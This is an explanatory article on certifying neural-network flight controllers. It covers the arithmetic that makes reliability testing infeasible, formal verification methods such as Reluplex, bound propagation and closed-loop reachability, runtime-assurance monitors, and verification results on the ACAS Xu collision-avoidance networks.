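# Neural-network flight controllers: why formal verification is costly and how runtime monitoring stands in for it in certification

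## What is a neural-network flight controller, and why is testing not enough?

A neural-network flight controller, also called a learned controller, is a program that uses a neural network to choose an aircraft's control commands or manoeuvres. A neural network is a large formula whose numerical settings are set by training on data or in simulation. NASA and Boeing began flying neural networks on a modified F-15 in 1999 to help pilots cope with damage, and later networks have steered drones, fought mock dogfights and located runways in camera images. Before such a program may control an aircraft carrying passengers, its makers must convince an aviation authority that it will not cause a crash. Neither testing nor reading the program can provide enough evidence of this.

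An unmanned aircraft flying 300 metres above the ground meets another aircraft at the same height, and its neural network commands a descent. If the aircraft is soon sinking at 30 metres per second, and a pull-up can reduce that rate by 5 metres per second every second, levelling off takes 30² / (2 × 5) = 90 metres of height. The descent is routine near 300 metres, but if the network is still commanding it as the aircraft passes through 90 metres, no later command can prevent a crash. Someone must therefore show beforehand that the network never commands a descent for that long, at any speed or weight, in any wind, whatever the other aircraft does.

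### The control loop

Sensors measure quantities such as airspeed, height and attitude, and the flight computer combines the readings into an estimate of the aircraft's state, written as a list of numbers x. The controller turns the state into a command u, such as an elevator angle or a rate of descent. Physics determines how fast the state then changes, given the current state and the command: ẋ = F(x, u). The sensors measure the new state and the loop repeats, typically ten or more times a second.

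Each command therefore affects the controller's next input, so small errors can add up until the aircraft is in a state that the training never covered. For the same reason, nobody can call a command safe or unsafe on its own. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) define safety as a property of the whole loop. By their definition, an aircraft above its minimum height is not safe if its speed and controller will inevitably carry it below.

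### What the network computes

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For collision avoidance, the inputs might be the distance and bearing of the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and the outputs might be a score for each possible manoeuvre. The network computes the outputs through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This common type of unit is called a ReLU (rectified linear unit), and a layer of them computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where x holds the numbers from the previous layer, W the weights and b the constants. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, either to match known right answers or, in reinforcement learning, to get more reward through trial and error.

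The most closely studied neural networks in aviation belong to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They are small, with 300 units each according to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026). Even so, each network has about 13,000 weights, which connect five inputs, six layers of fifty units and five outputs.

A conventional program might contain a line that forbids a descent below 150 metres. A reviewer can find the line, match it to a written requirement and test it on both sides of the limit. Certification depends on this process, since developers must connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and test each one (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, 2026). In a neural network, the same rule, if training has produced it at all, is spread over thousands of weights that also affect every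 other decision. Nobody can tell by looking at the weights whether the network makes an exception at 140 metres when a fast aircraft approaches from the left. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) judges most such systems unsuited to traditional verification, partly because their behaviour comes largely from the training data rather than the code.

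### Kinds of learned controller, and which have flown

Collision-avoidance networks act least directly on the control surfaces. They choose an advisory, such as "turn left", and a pilot or autopilot carries it out. The designers of the ACAS X family modelled encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities, and derived a policy from that model. For ACAS Xu, the policy was then compressed into a set of deep neural networks, as Baheri and colleagues describe. These networks are known mainly as a test case for verification software, and most of the published results on them are simulations and proofs.

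Inner-loop controllers move the elevator, ailerons and rudder directly, and engineers now often train them by reinforcement learning. Two flight programmes on full-sized aircraft each match only part of that description. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of the F-15 programme, in which the controller was a neural network but was not trained by reinforcement learning. From 2006 to 2008 the network adjusted itself in flight and added corrections to a conventional control law. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes) reports on flights with a simulated jammed stabilator, the movable tail surface that controls pitch. Emami and colleagues write that, across the programme, the network improved pitch control under simulated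 structural damage, but with failed control surfaces the results ranged from a slight gain to occasional rolling oscillations that the pilot's inputs reinforced.

The other programme used reinforcement learning without a neural network. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes flights of a Cessna Citation II business jet in 2022 and 2023 with a control law that started every trial with no information about the aircraft. The law spent roughly the first 20 seconds learning how the jet responded, then had to follow commanded pitch or roll rates. Sixteen of 21 trials met the specification. In two of the five failures, the law had learned an inverted model of the aircraft. The team chose this method partly because it learns a simple linear model, whose few parameters make it easier to interpret and so easier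 to clear for flight.

Camera-based guidance uses a neural network to find the runway or taxiway in an image. A conventional autopilot may then do the steering, so the network often handles only perception. The Swiss company Daedalean worked with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on this kind of landing guidance, and the FAA published a 140-page report on it in 2022. According to Fliegerfaust's *AI in commercial aviation*, aircraft manufacturers are also testing camera assistance for diversion, landing and taxiing, always with the crew in the loop.

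Air-combat agents have gone furthest in real flight. The US Air Force and the research agency DARPA flew them on the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots aboard, and in 2023 tested them against a crewed F-16. A smaller experiment shows more clearly how training leaves gaps. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a learned policy steered a small aircraft at virtual targets, six times at a stationary one and eight times at a moving one. The policy intercepted them much as it had in simulation. But each simulated engagement had ended at the target, so training had not covered what to do after reaching it. The real aircraft flew on through the target, and in three of the six stationary runs the policy then made an aggressive manoeuvre to get it back in view.

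As of December 2026, no authority appears to have approved a learned controller for passenger aircraft. *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that airlines use machine learning to plan flights, predict repairs and inspect airframes, but that AI "still isn't flying the airplane". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. The rules cover systems that assist people or work with them, and by September 2026 EASA had not yet responded to public comments on the proposal (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026).

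### How safe is safe enough

Authorities grade each aircraft function by the worst effect its failure could have. The grade determines how rare the failure must be and the function's development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop it. The scale for large passenger aircraft is as follows.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | DAL |
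|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants, or a large loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Possible injuries, much higher crew workload | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

The top row is the regulatory standard of "extremely improbable", which means about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Levy and Perl give flight control as the example of a function that must meet it. A network whose failure could crash a passenger aircraft belongs in that row unless something else on board prevents the crash.

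PilotEye, the learned system that has come closest to approval, has a more modest aim. Developed by Daedalean with the avionics maker Avidyne, it uses a neural network to spot other aircraft and leaves the pilot to avoid them. AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, reported that Daedalean sought certification at DAL C and expected it by the end of 2025. There seems to have been no announcement of certification since. Meanwhile, AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that Destinus would buy Daedalean and put the technology into unmanned aircraft.

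### The testing arithmetic

If a controller fails catastrophically at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without such a failure is e^(−λT). Testers who see no catastrophic failure in T hours can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate for which that chance is below 5%. Solving e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 2.996/T, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T.

Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁹ per hour requires T to reach 3 billion hours. One aircraft flying continuously would take about 340,000 years to accumulate those hours. A thousand aircraft would take about 340 years, with no catastrophic failures and no software changes during that time. Retraining the network produces a different controller, so the count of hours would have to restart from zero.

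Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), made this argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and calculated that the expected wait for the first failure was 1,141,550 years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000. They added that cost rarely allows testing more than ten units.

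Even if testers fix the faults they find and extrapolate the improvement, showing that a program is reliable enough can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from published data on an experimental program whose chance of failure per input had dropped from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. On the fitted trend, the program would be reliable enough after 23 removals. The later bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the last one alone would take hundreds of thousands of years, and this estimate assumes that the trend holds far beyond the data.

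Simulated flight hours could add to real ones, but they count only if the simulator produces gusts, sensor faults and odd traffic as often as they occur in real flight, and reproduces the aircraft's response to them. For events that happen once in a billion hours, nobody has the flight data to check that. Speed is less of an obstacle than it was in 1993, when Butler and Finelli saw little hope of testing a flight control system much faster than real time, because it handles ten or more inputs a second and someone has to check each answer. Computing has since become far cheaper, and a simulator that ran a thousand times faster than real time on each of ten thousand processors would finish 3 billion hours in under two weeks. But fast simulators also tend to be less realistic. Baheri and colleagues note that low-fidelity simulators get their speed from strong simplifying assumptions, and that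 realistic ones run much more slowly. The interceptor that flew through its target is a small example of what a simulator can leave out.

The same limits of testing apply to conventional software. No one has tested a conventional autopilot for 3 billion hours before its first passenger flight, and the aviation software standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development metrics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that the available methods did not give results anyone could trust. For conventional software, authorities rely instead on a disciplined development process, above all on tracing each piece of code to a requirement. A network's weights can't be traced this way, so a neural-network controller lacks the evidence that makes up for the limits of testing in conventional software.

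### Two ways round the limit

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually found or checked by software, that a system meets a stated property for every input in a stated range. Tests at 150 and 151 metres cannot guarantee how the system behaves at heights between them, but a proof covers every combination of height, speed and bearing in the range. It doesn't require an estimate of how often each combination occurs. For the descending aircraft, the property might be that the network never scores "descend" highest when the height is below some limit.

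A runtime monitor checks during flight whether a stated condition still holds. Baheri and colleagues propose one for drones that works out every position the aircraft could reach over the next several seconds and raises an alert, or hands over to a backup controller, if any of them breaks a safety rule. Runtime assurance combines a monitor with the switch and fallback action it triggers. The US Air Force already uses the idea with human pilots, in a system that pulls an F-16 up when it is about to hit the ground. Runtime assurance does not depend on how the main controller works internally, so engineers can retrain a network without repeating the safety proof. However, Hobbs and colleagues caution that it is meant to add to some existing confidence in that controller, not replace it.

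During the descent over low ground, a monitor would compare the aircraft's height with the 90 metres that a pull-up needs, plus a margin, and would start the pull-up itself if the height fell to that limit. The proof then has to cover the comparison, the switch and the pull-up, but not the network's 13,000 weights.

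## Why does proving a property of the network take so much computation?

A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of early ACAS Xu prototypes. One property is that the network chooses "strong right" if an intruder is near and approaching from the left. Here the region is a range for each of the five inputs: the intruder's distance, bearing and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The condition is that "strong right" gets the best of the five scores. The query covers only one of the thousands of decisions made in a row during a flight.

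The software that answers the query, called a verifier, looks for a counterexample, which is an input in the region whose outputs break the condition. Finding one disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it.

ReLUs make this search hard. Without them the network would be a single linear formula, and the query would be a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of variables. A ReLU has two linear pieces, and is called active when its total is positive and inactive when its total is negative. If some inputs in the region make the unit active and others make it inactive, no single linear formula describes it across the region. The verifier can then split the query into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. Once it has fixed the state of every unit, the network is linear and the verifier can decide that case with one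 linear program.

### A network with two units

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals the absolute value of x, so for x between −1 and 1 its output lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic, the bounding method that takes the least computation, finds a range for each unit separately and adds the ranges. Each unit's output lies in [0, 1], so the method gives [0, 2] for the sum. This upper bound is twice the true maximum because interval arithmetic ignores that both units have the same input. The first unit reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, so they can't both reach 1 at once.

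Splitting at zero gives the exact answer. When x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the total is x. When x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the total is −x. The total lies in [0, 1] in both cases. To prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, a verifier must therefore either check both cases or use a better bounding method.

Each additional undecided unit can double the number of cases. If all 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network are undecided, there are 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units, or about 10⁹⁰. A computer that solved a billion linear programs a second, one for each pattern, would need about 10⁸¹ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

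Most of those patterns are impossible, just as "both active" is impossible in the small network except at x = 0, but a general-purpose solver may take a long time to rule them out. Katz and colleagues gave five solvers eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi did best, answering three, while two of the others answered none. Gurobi was quick when it could avoid splitting but ran out of time whenever it could not.

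### NP-completeness

No known method avoids this blow-up on every query. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is easy to check, and here anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

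The proof turns another NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations, and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not b" becomes 1 − b. The example clause becomes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + (1 − b) + c)),

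which is 1 if at least one of the three terms is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The network adds up the y values, so with m clauses its output is m exactly when every clause is true.

A network's inputs are real numbers, so the query must also exclude values such as 0.5. Two more ReLUs per variable can do this. The expression max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) equals the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1, and the query requires these distances to add up to zero. (*Reluplex* prints a different expression for this step, which allows x = 0.5, but the one given here repairs the proof.) A verifier that can determine whether the output reaches m therefore also determines whether the formula can be satisfied.

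NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many queries are far easier. In VNN-COMP, an annual competition, the organisers run verifiers on the same queries with equally priced hardware. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that one set of queries consisted of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Three verifiers solved all 100. Random formulas of that size are also easy for ordinary 3-SAT software.

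### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Until October 2026, most computer scientists accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger statement about 3-SAT. It says that for some constant δ > 0, every algorithm needs at least 2^(δn) steps on the worst formulas with n variables. The translation above turns a formula with n variables and c clauses into a network with c + 2n ReLUs, and the hardest formulas need only a fixed number of clauses per variable. So the hypothesis also implied that the worst verification queries take time exponential in the number of ReLUs.

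AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic have refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow (2026) describes OpenAI's computer-checked proof in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic (2026) published its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The exponent in the new running time grows more slowly than n, which removes the assumed exponential lower bound for 3-SAT and the bound for network verification that depended on it.

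NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis and still holds. The P versus NP question, which remains open, asks whether any NP-complete problem has an algorithm whose running time grows only as a power of the problem's size.

The new algorithm would not necessarily give a fast verifier either. The existing translation turns formulas into networks, but using the algorithm would require turning the network into a formula, with true-or-false variables for the bits in every multiplication and addition. For a network with 13,000 weights, that probably means millions of variables. A running time of 2^(n/log₂ n) for n variables, for example, would be enough to refute the hypothesis, but with a million variables it comes to about 2^50,000 steps, so trying all 2³⁰⁰ patterns would be quicker.

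### Reluplex

Reluplex extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, so that it puts off splitting for as long as possible. It represents each ReLU by a pair of variables, one for the total going in and one for the output. It then lets the two disagree for a while, and repairs them as it goes:

1. Set every variable to zero, and write the network's weighted sums as linear equations.
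2. If a variable is outside its allowed range, move it back inside and adjust the others so that the equations still hold.
3. If a ReLU's two variables disagree, change one to match the other. This may push something else out of range, which sends the algorithm back to step 2.
4. If the same ReLU has needed five repairs, split on it, and try the active and inactive cases separately.
5. Along the way, use the equations to narrow the variables' ranges. If a ReLU's total can no longer be negative, or no longer positive, its state is settled without a split.
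6. If a variable's lower limit rises above its upper limit, the current case is impossible. Go back to the split that caused the conflict, which may be several splits earlier.

The search ends when every constraint holds, which gives a counterexample, or when every case has proved impossible, which proves the property.

Katz and colleagues illustrate the method on the two-unit network above by asking whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at zero, so the output is too low and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To satisfy the output equation, Reluplex must then raise the output of one of the units to 0.5, and it chooses the first. That unit's total is still 0, which doesn't match its output, so Reluplex raises the total to 0.5 as well. The remaining equations force the input to 0.5 and the second unit's total to −0.5, for which an output of 0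 is correct. All the constraints now hold, and Reluplex has found an answer without splitting.

Reluplex took between 2 and 93 seconds on each of the eight queries on which the general-purpose solvers failed. The ten properties of the ACAS Xu prototypes were much harder. This table shows the total running time for six of them across the networks that Katz and colleagues checked.

| Property | Result | Total time |
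|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the network never chooses "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network chooses "strong right" | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
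| If the vertical separation is large, the network never chooses a strong turn | Timed out on 1 network | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the network repeats it or chooses "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in 1 network | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row confirmed what simulation had already shown, that the network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. The slowest proof for a single network was of a different property and took 50 hours. In all, Reluplex gave 166 answers in about ten days of computing and timed out five times.

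Those times are long for such small networks but far below the worst case. For the property in the first row, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits across 41 networks, or about 37,000 per network. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs, narrower ranges determined whether each of the others was active or inactive. They used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, which leaves a small risk that rounding errors make an answer wrong.

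### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The leading verifiers now calculate a guaranteed limit on the output instead of searching for values that satisfy every equation. If the limit meets the condition, the property holds everywhere in the region.

Suppose an undecided ReLU has a total z between a negative number l and a positive number u. Its output never rises above the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of its graph, or falls below the line αz, for any slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier replaces each undecided unit with these two lines and works backwards from the output, layer by layer, until it has a linear formula in the inputs that the true output cannot exceed. The largest value of that formula over a box of inputs is easy to calculate. The work is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast.

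For the two-unit network, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1 because the x terms cancel. Keeping track of x gives the true upper limit without a split, whereas interval arithmetic gave 2.

Straight lines aren't always enough. Let g(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½), again for x between −1 and 1. The output is 0 up to x = 0, rises to ½ at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Suppose the property is that g never exceeds 0.6. The first unit is at most (x + 1)/2. The second enters with a minus sign, so the verifier uses its lower line, α(x − ½), and the limit on g becomes

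(x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − ½).

With α = 0, the largest value of this expression is 1. The best choice, α = ¼, lowers it to 0.75, which is still too high to prove the property.

The verifier now branches on the sign of x. If x is at most 0, both units are inactive and g is 0. If x is at least 0, the first unit equals x exactly, and the limit becomes x − 2α(x − ½), which is ½ when α = ½. Both cases stay below 0.6, so one split completes the proof.

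Branch and bound repeats this on a large scale. The verifier discards every case whose limit meets the condition, splits the remaining ones again, and stops when none are left or when it finds a counterexample. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021. The α in its name refers to the adjustable slopes, which the program tunes automatically, and the β refers to further adjustable numbers that account for each split when the program calculates the limit. *Clip-and-Verify*, a recent paper by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, adds a step that cuts away parts of a case that already meet the condition before the next split. They reported that on one set of control problems this reduced the problem size and the running time by more than half.

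In the worst case, the number of splits still grows exponentially. Tighter limits help because the verifier can discard a case early, before splitting it into more cases.

### Is a few thousand neurons the limit?

Levy and Perl write that exact verification becomes intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) write that the computation Reluplex needs grows exponentially with network size. They cite a comparison of verifiers for collision avoidance that found none that was both scalable and complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer if it has enough time. They propose correcting a network's errors with a stored table instead.

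Competition results do not support a fixed limit of that kind. In 2025, three verifiers answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries, including some on which Reluplex had timed out. Each query had a limit of 116 seconds, so each verifier took at most six hours in total. Some of the improvement comes from faster hardware, but verifiers have also solved queries on much larger networks. The next table gives the 2025 results of α,β-CROWN, counting a query as solved if the verifier proved the property or found a counterexample. Where the time limits varied, the table gives an average based on the six hours allowed for each set.

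| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per query | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks (artificial test cases) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | up to 11 min | 32 of 32 |
| Generators of road images, with a distance estimator | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | up to 17 min | 21 of 21 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | up to 20 min | 18 of 18 |
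| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |

A network's size alone does not determine whether a query about it is feasible to solve. α,β-CROWN solved every query about VGG16, which has about 13.5 million ReLUs, thousands of times the supposed limit. It solved fewer than two-thirds of the queries about the vision transformers, which have about one two-thousandth as many parameters as VGG16. The solved shares are not directly comparable, because the designers of the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets removed queries that a simple method could already prove.

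α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 queries (95%) in the main track of the 2025 competition. Its share falls to 92% without the 1,080 queries about sentence classifiers, which have only about 4,000 parameters. On CIFAR-100, another verifier, NNV, answered 190 of the 200 queries, but one of its methods offers only probabilistic guarantees. The organisers marked 19 of its 190 answers wrong under a slightly looser test of what counts as a counterexample.

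*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's main track grew to 3,373 queries about 467 networks in 2026, with a combined time limit of 132 hours. α,β-CROWN won again. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. Building a competitive verifier has evidently become much easier, though the verifiers still rely on bounding and splitting.

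The claim of a few thousand neurons is closer to the truth when an engineer wants to know exactly what fraction of a region consists of counterexamples, which is harder than determining whether the region contains any. Levy and Perl report that an exact method for this took hours on ACAS Xu networks and ran for more than 24 hours on slightly larger ones.

### What makes a query hard

The number of neurons matters mainly because it affects how many stay undecided. A ReLU that is active throughout the region is part of a linear formula, and one that is inactive throughout can be removed. A tool called ReluSplitter makes the same property harder to prove by rewriting a network so that more neurons are undecided but the outputs stay the same for every input. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of the queries in the 2025 set based on this tool, some of which were adapted from ACAS Xu queries.

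A network with few inputs is easier to verify because the verifier can split the input region instead of the ReLUs. Halving the range of each of five inputs makes 32 smaller boxes, whereas halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values makes 2³⁰⁷². Networks with tens of millions of parameters can therefore be manageable if they have only two or five inputs. One competition set joins a camera-based controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway to a second network that generates the camera image, leaving only four inputs to split: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two values for the surroundings. Six of the seven verifiers in 2025 solved all 60 queries. However, a proof covers only images that the second network can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

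Region size had a dramatic effect in the Reluplex experiments. Katz and colleagues took five arbitrary inputs to an ACAS Xu network and asked whether the advisory stayed the same when every input value could change by up to δ. For one of the five, the proof took these times:

| δ | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 6 | 221 | 1,331 | 4,344 | 14,560 |

With the same network and number of inputs, making the region ten times wider in each direction made the proof about 2,400 times slower. A wider region lets more ReLUs change state.

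The main reason for caution about VGG16 is that its queries allow only small changes to a particular picture, in some cases to a single pixel. Another competition set tests whether a classifier still recognises an object when the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof about a flight controller has to cover whole ranges of distance, speed and angle, as the ACAS Xu properties do. Some competition queries cover an entire bounded state space, for networks that help to show that a control system stays safe, but those networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 of these queries in 2025, and the runner-up, NeuralSAT, solved 10. Nobody has shown that a verifier can cover everything the camera might see when a controller takes raw camera images as input.

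Training can make a network easier to verify. Certified training rewards a network for outputs that a verifier can bound tightly, as well as for correct answers. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained in this way, on which α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It ran out of time on 2,994, or 5%, but the rate varied widely between networks:

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Largest pixel change | Correct on unaltered images | Timeouts |
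|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 84% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85% | 14.3% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | under 58% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | under 58% | 1.3% |

Widening the network doubled the timeouts in the first pair and made no difference in the second. The second pair also had far fewer timeouts, even though each pixel could change four times as much, because those networks were trained for the larger changes. Part of the gap exists because they misclassify over 40% of images before any change, and a misclassified image is already a counterexample. Among correctly classified images, the standard-width networks timed out on about 8% in the first pair and 2% in the second. The second pair's proofs were easier, but its accuracy was much lower, at under 58% compared with 84%. The loss might be smaller for a collision-avoidance network, which has far fewer inputs than an image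 classifier, but these results do not measure it.

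## Why is it harder to prove that the aircraft stays safe?

Reluplex proved for 42 ACAS Xu networks that an intruder directly ahead never produces the advisory "clear of conflict". That proof covers a single advisory. The network issues a new one every second, and it may reverse the turn it just advised, or the turn may be too slow to get the aircraft out of the way. An encounter can last more than two minutes, so whether the aircraft collide can depend on over a hundred consecutive advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. To prove that the aircraft stays in the safe set, an engineer has to analyse the whole control loop over time, which is called closed-loop verification.

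### Closed-loop reachability

The usual method computes reachable sets. A reachable set contains every state the aircraft could be in after a given time, from a given set of starting states. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step of the loop as

x(k+1) = x(k) + (F(x(k)) + B·u(x(k)) + ε)·δ.

Here F describes how the state changes without any command, u is the network's command, B converts the command into its effect on the state, ε is a disturbance such as a gust, within stated limits, and δ is the time step. A verifier applies the formula to whole sets of states:

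1. Choose a set of starting states, such as all heights between 290 and 310 metres with all sink rates up to 5 metres per second.
2. Bound the commands that the network could give anywhere in the set. This is a query about a single network, like those in the previous section.
3. Calculate every state that the aircraft could reach in one time step under any of those commands and disturbances.
4. If the new set contains no unsafe state, go back to step 2 and use it as the starting set.

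If the sets stay clear of the unsafe states for 100 steps, the aircraft is safe for 100 steps from every starting state.

Exact reachable sets soon become too complicated to store, so verifiers enclose them in simpler, slightly larger shapes such as boxes. This method, called over-approximation, includes every state the aircraft can reach, but also some it can't. The result is therefore inconclusive if the enlarged set includes an unsafe state.

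The added states can accumulate quickly. Suppose an aircraft is up to 10 metres above or below its intended height, and its controller halves the error every second. After ten seconds the true error is at most 1 centimetre. A crude verifier bounds the correction separately from the error. It adds a correction between −5 and +5 metres to an error between −10 and +10, and gets a range of −15 to +15. That range includes an aircraft that is 10 metres too high and climbs another 5, which the controller would never command. The range grows by a factor of 1.5 every second, so after ten seconds the bound is ±577 metres.

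Keeping the command as a formula in the state removes this error, as it did for the two-unit network in the previous section. But the bounds on a real network are rarely exact, and any looseness in one step's bounds enlarges the starting set for the next. Akinwande and colleagues divide existing tools into two families. The first computes the set of possible states one step at a time, which is fast but loses too much precision. The second encodes the network and the aircraft's equations as a single optimisation problem, which is precise but does not scale to large networks. For example, chaining 150 decisions by a 300-unit network gives a problem with 45,000 ReLUs. Their program, CLIPPER, applies branch and bound to the network and the equations together, and they report a significant improvement over both families.

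### The cost of dimension

Splitting the starting set into small cells also tightens the bounds. In the height example, the crude method makes the next range too wide by the width of the current one, so 1-metre cells cut the first step's excess from 20 metres to 1.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 cells per axis, a system with three state variables needs 10⁶ cells. A rigid aircraft usually has twelve state variables (three each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate), so it needs 10²⁴. A computer that handled a billion cells per second would finish one time step in a millisecond for the three-variable system and in about 30 million years for the aircraft.

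Engineers avoid the full grid where they can, for example by splitting only the starting set or leaving out variables that don't affect the property. For two aircraft on a collision course, only their relative position, relative heading and speeds affect the outcome.

### Collisions with the early ACAS Xu networks

*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) used this simplification to analyse a complete collision-avoidance loop. The controller switches between 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Every second, the selected network outputs an advisory for no turn, a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn of 3 degrees per second.

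Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the networks, namely that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. The two aircraft start more than 18.5 kilometres apart, and a near mid-air collision means they come within about 150 metres horizontally with no vertical separation. The analysis checks for this once a second.

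Their method rounds the state to a grid before the network receives it. All states in a cell then get the same command, so a single run of the network gives the command for the whole cell. The verifier doesn't need to bound any ReLUs, and the size of the network hardly matters. It then works backwards from the collisions:

1. Take a cell of collision states and one of the five possible last advisories.
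2. Calculate exactly which states lead there in one second under that advisory. This is possible because the equations are linear while the turn rate is constant.
3. Run the networks on those states, and discard any for which they would have given a different advisory.
4. Repeat with the remaining states. If none remain, the aircraft cannot reach that collision. If the separation grows beyond 18.5 kilometres, the search has found a path from a legitimate start to a collision.

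The rounding could itself cause a collision, so Bak and Tran replayed each path on the original networks. If the original system avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and searched again.

Bak and Tran first tried to prove safety at every speed in the networks' operating range, which meant dividing the collision states into 1,267,200 cells. The search usually found a counterexample within a minute, and the original networks failed on it too. In one counterexample, a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as the intruder comes into range but still can't get clear in time. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the numerical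 value of its bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause of the switch.

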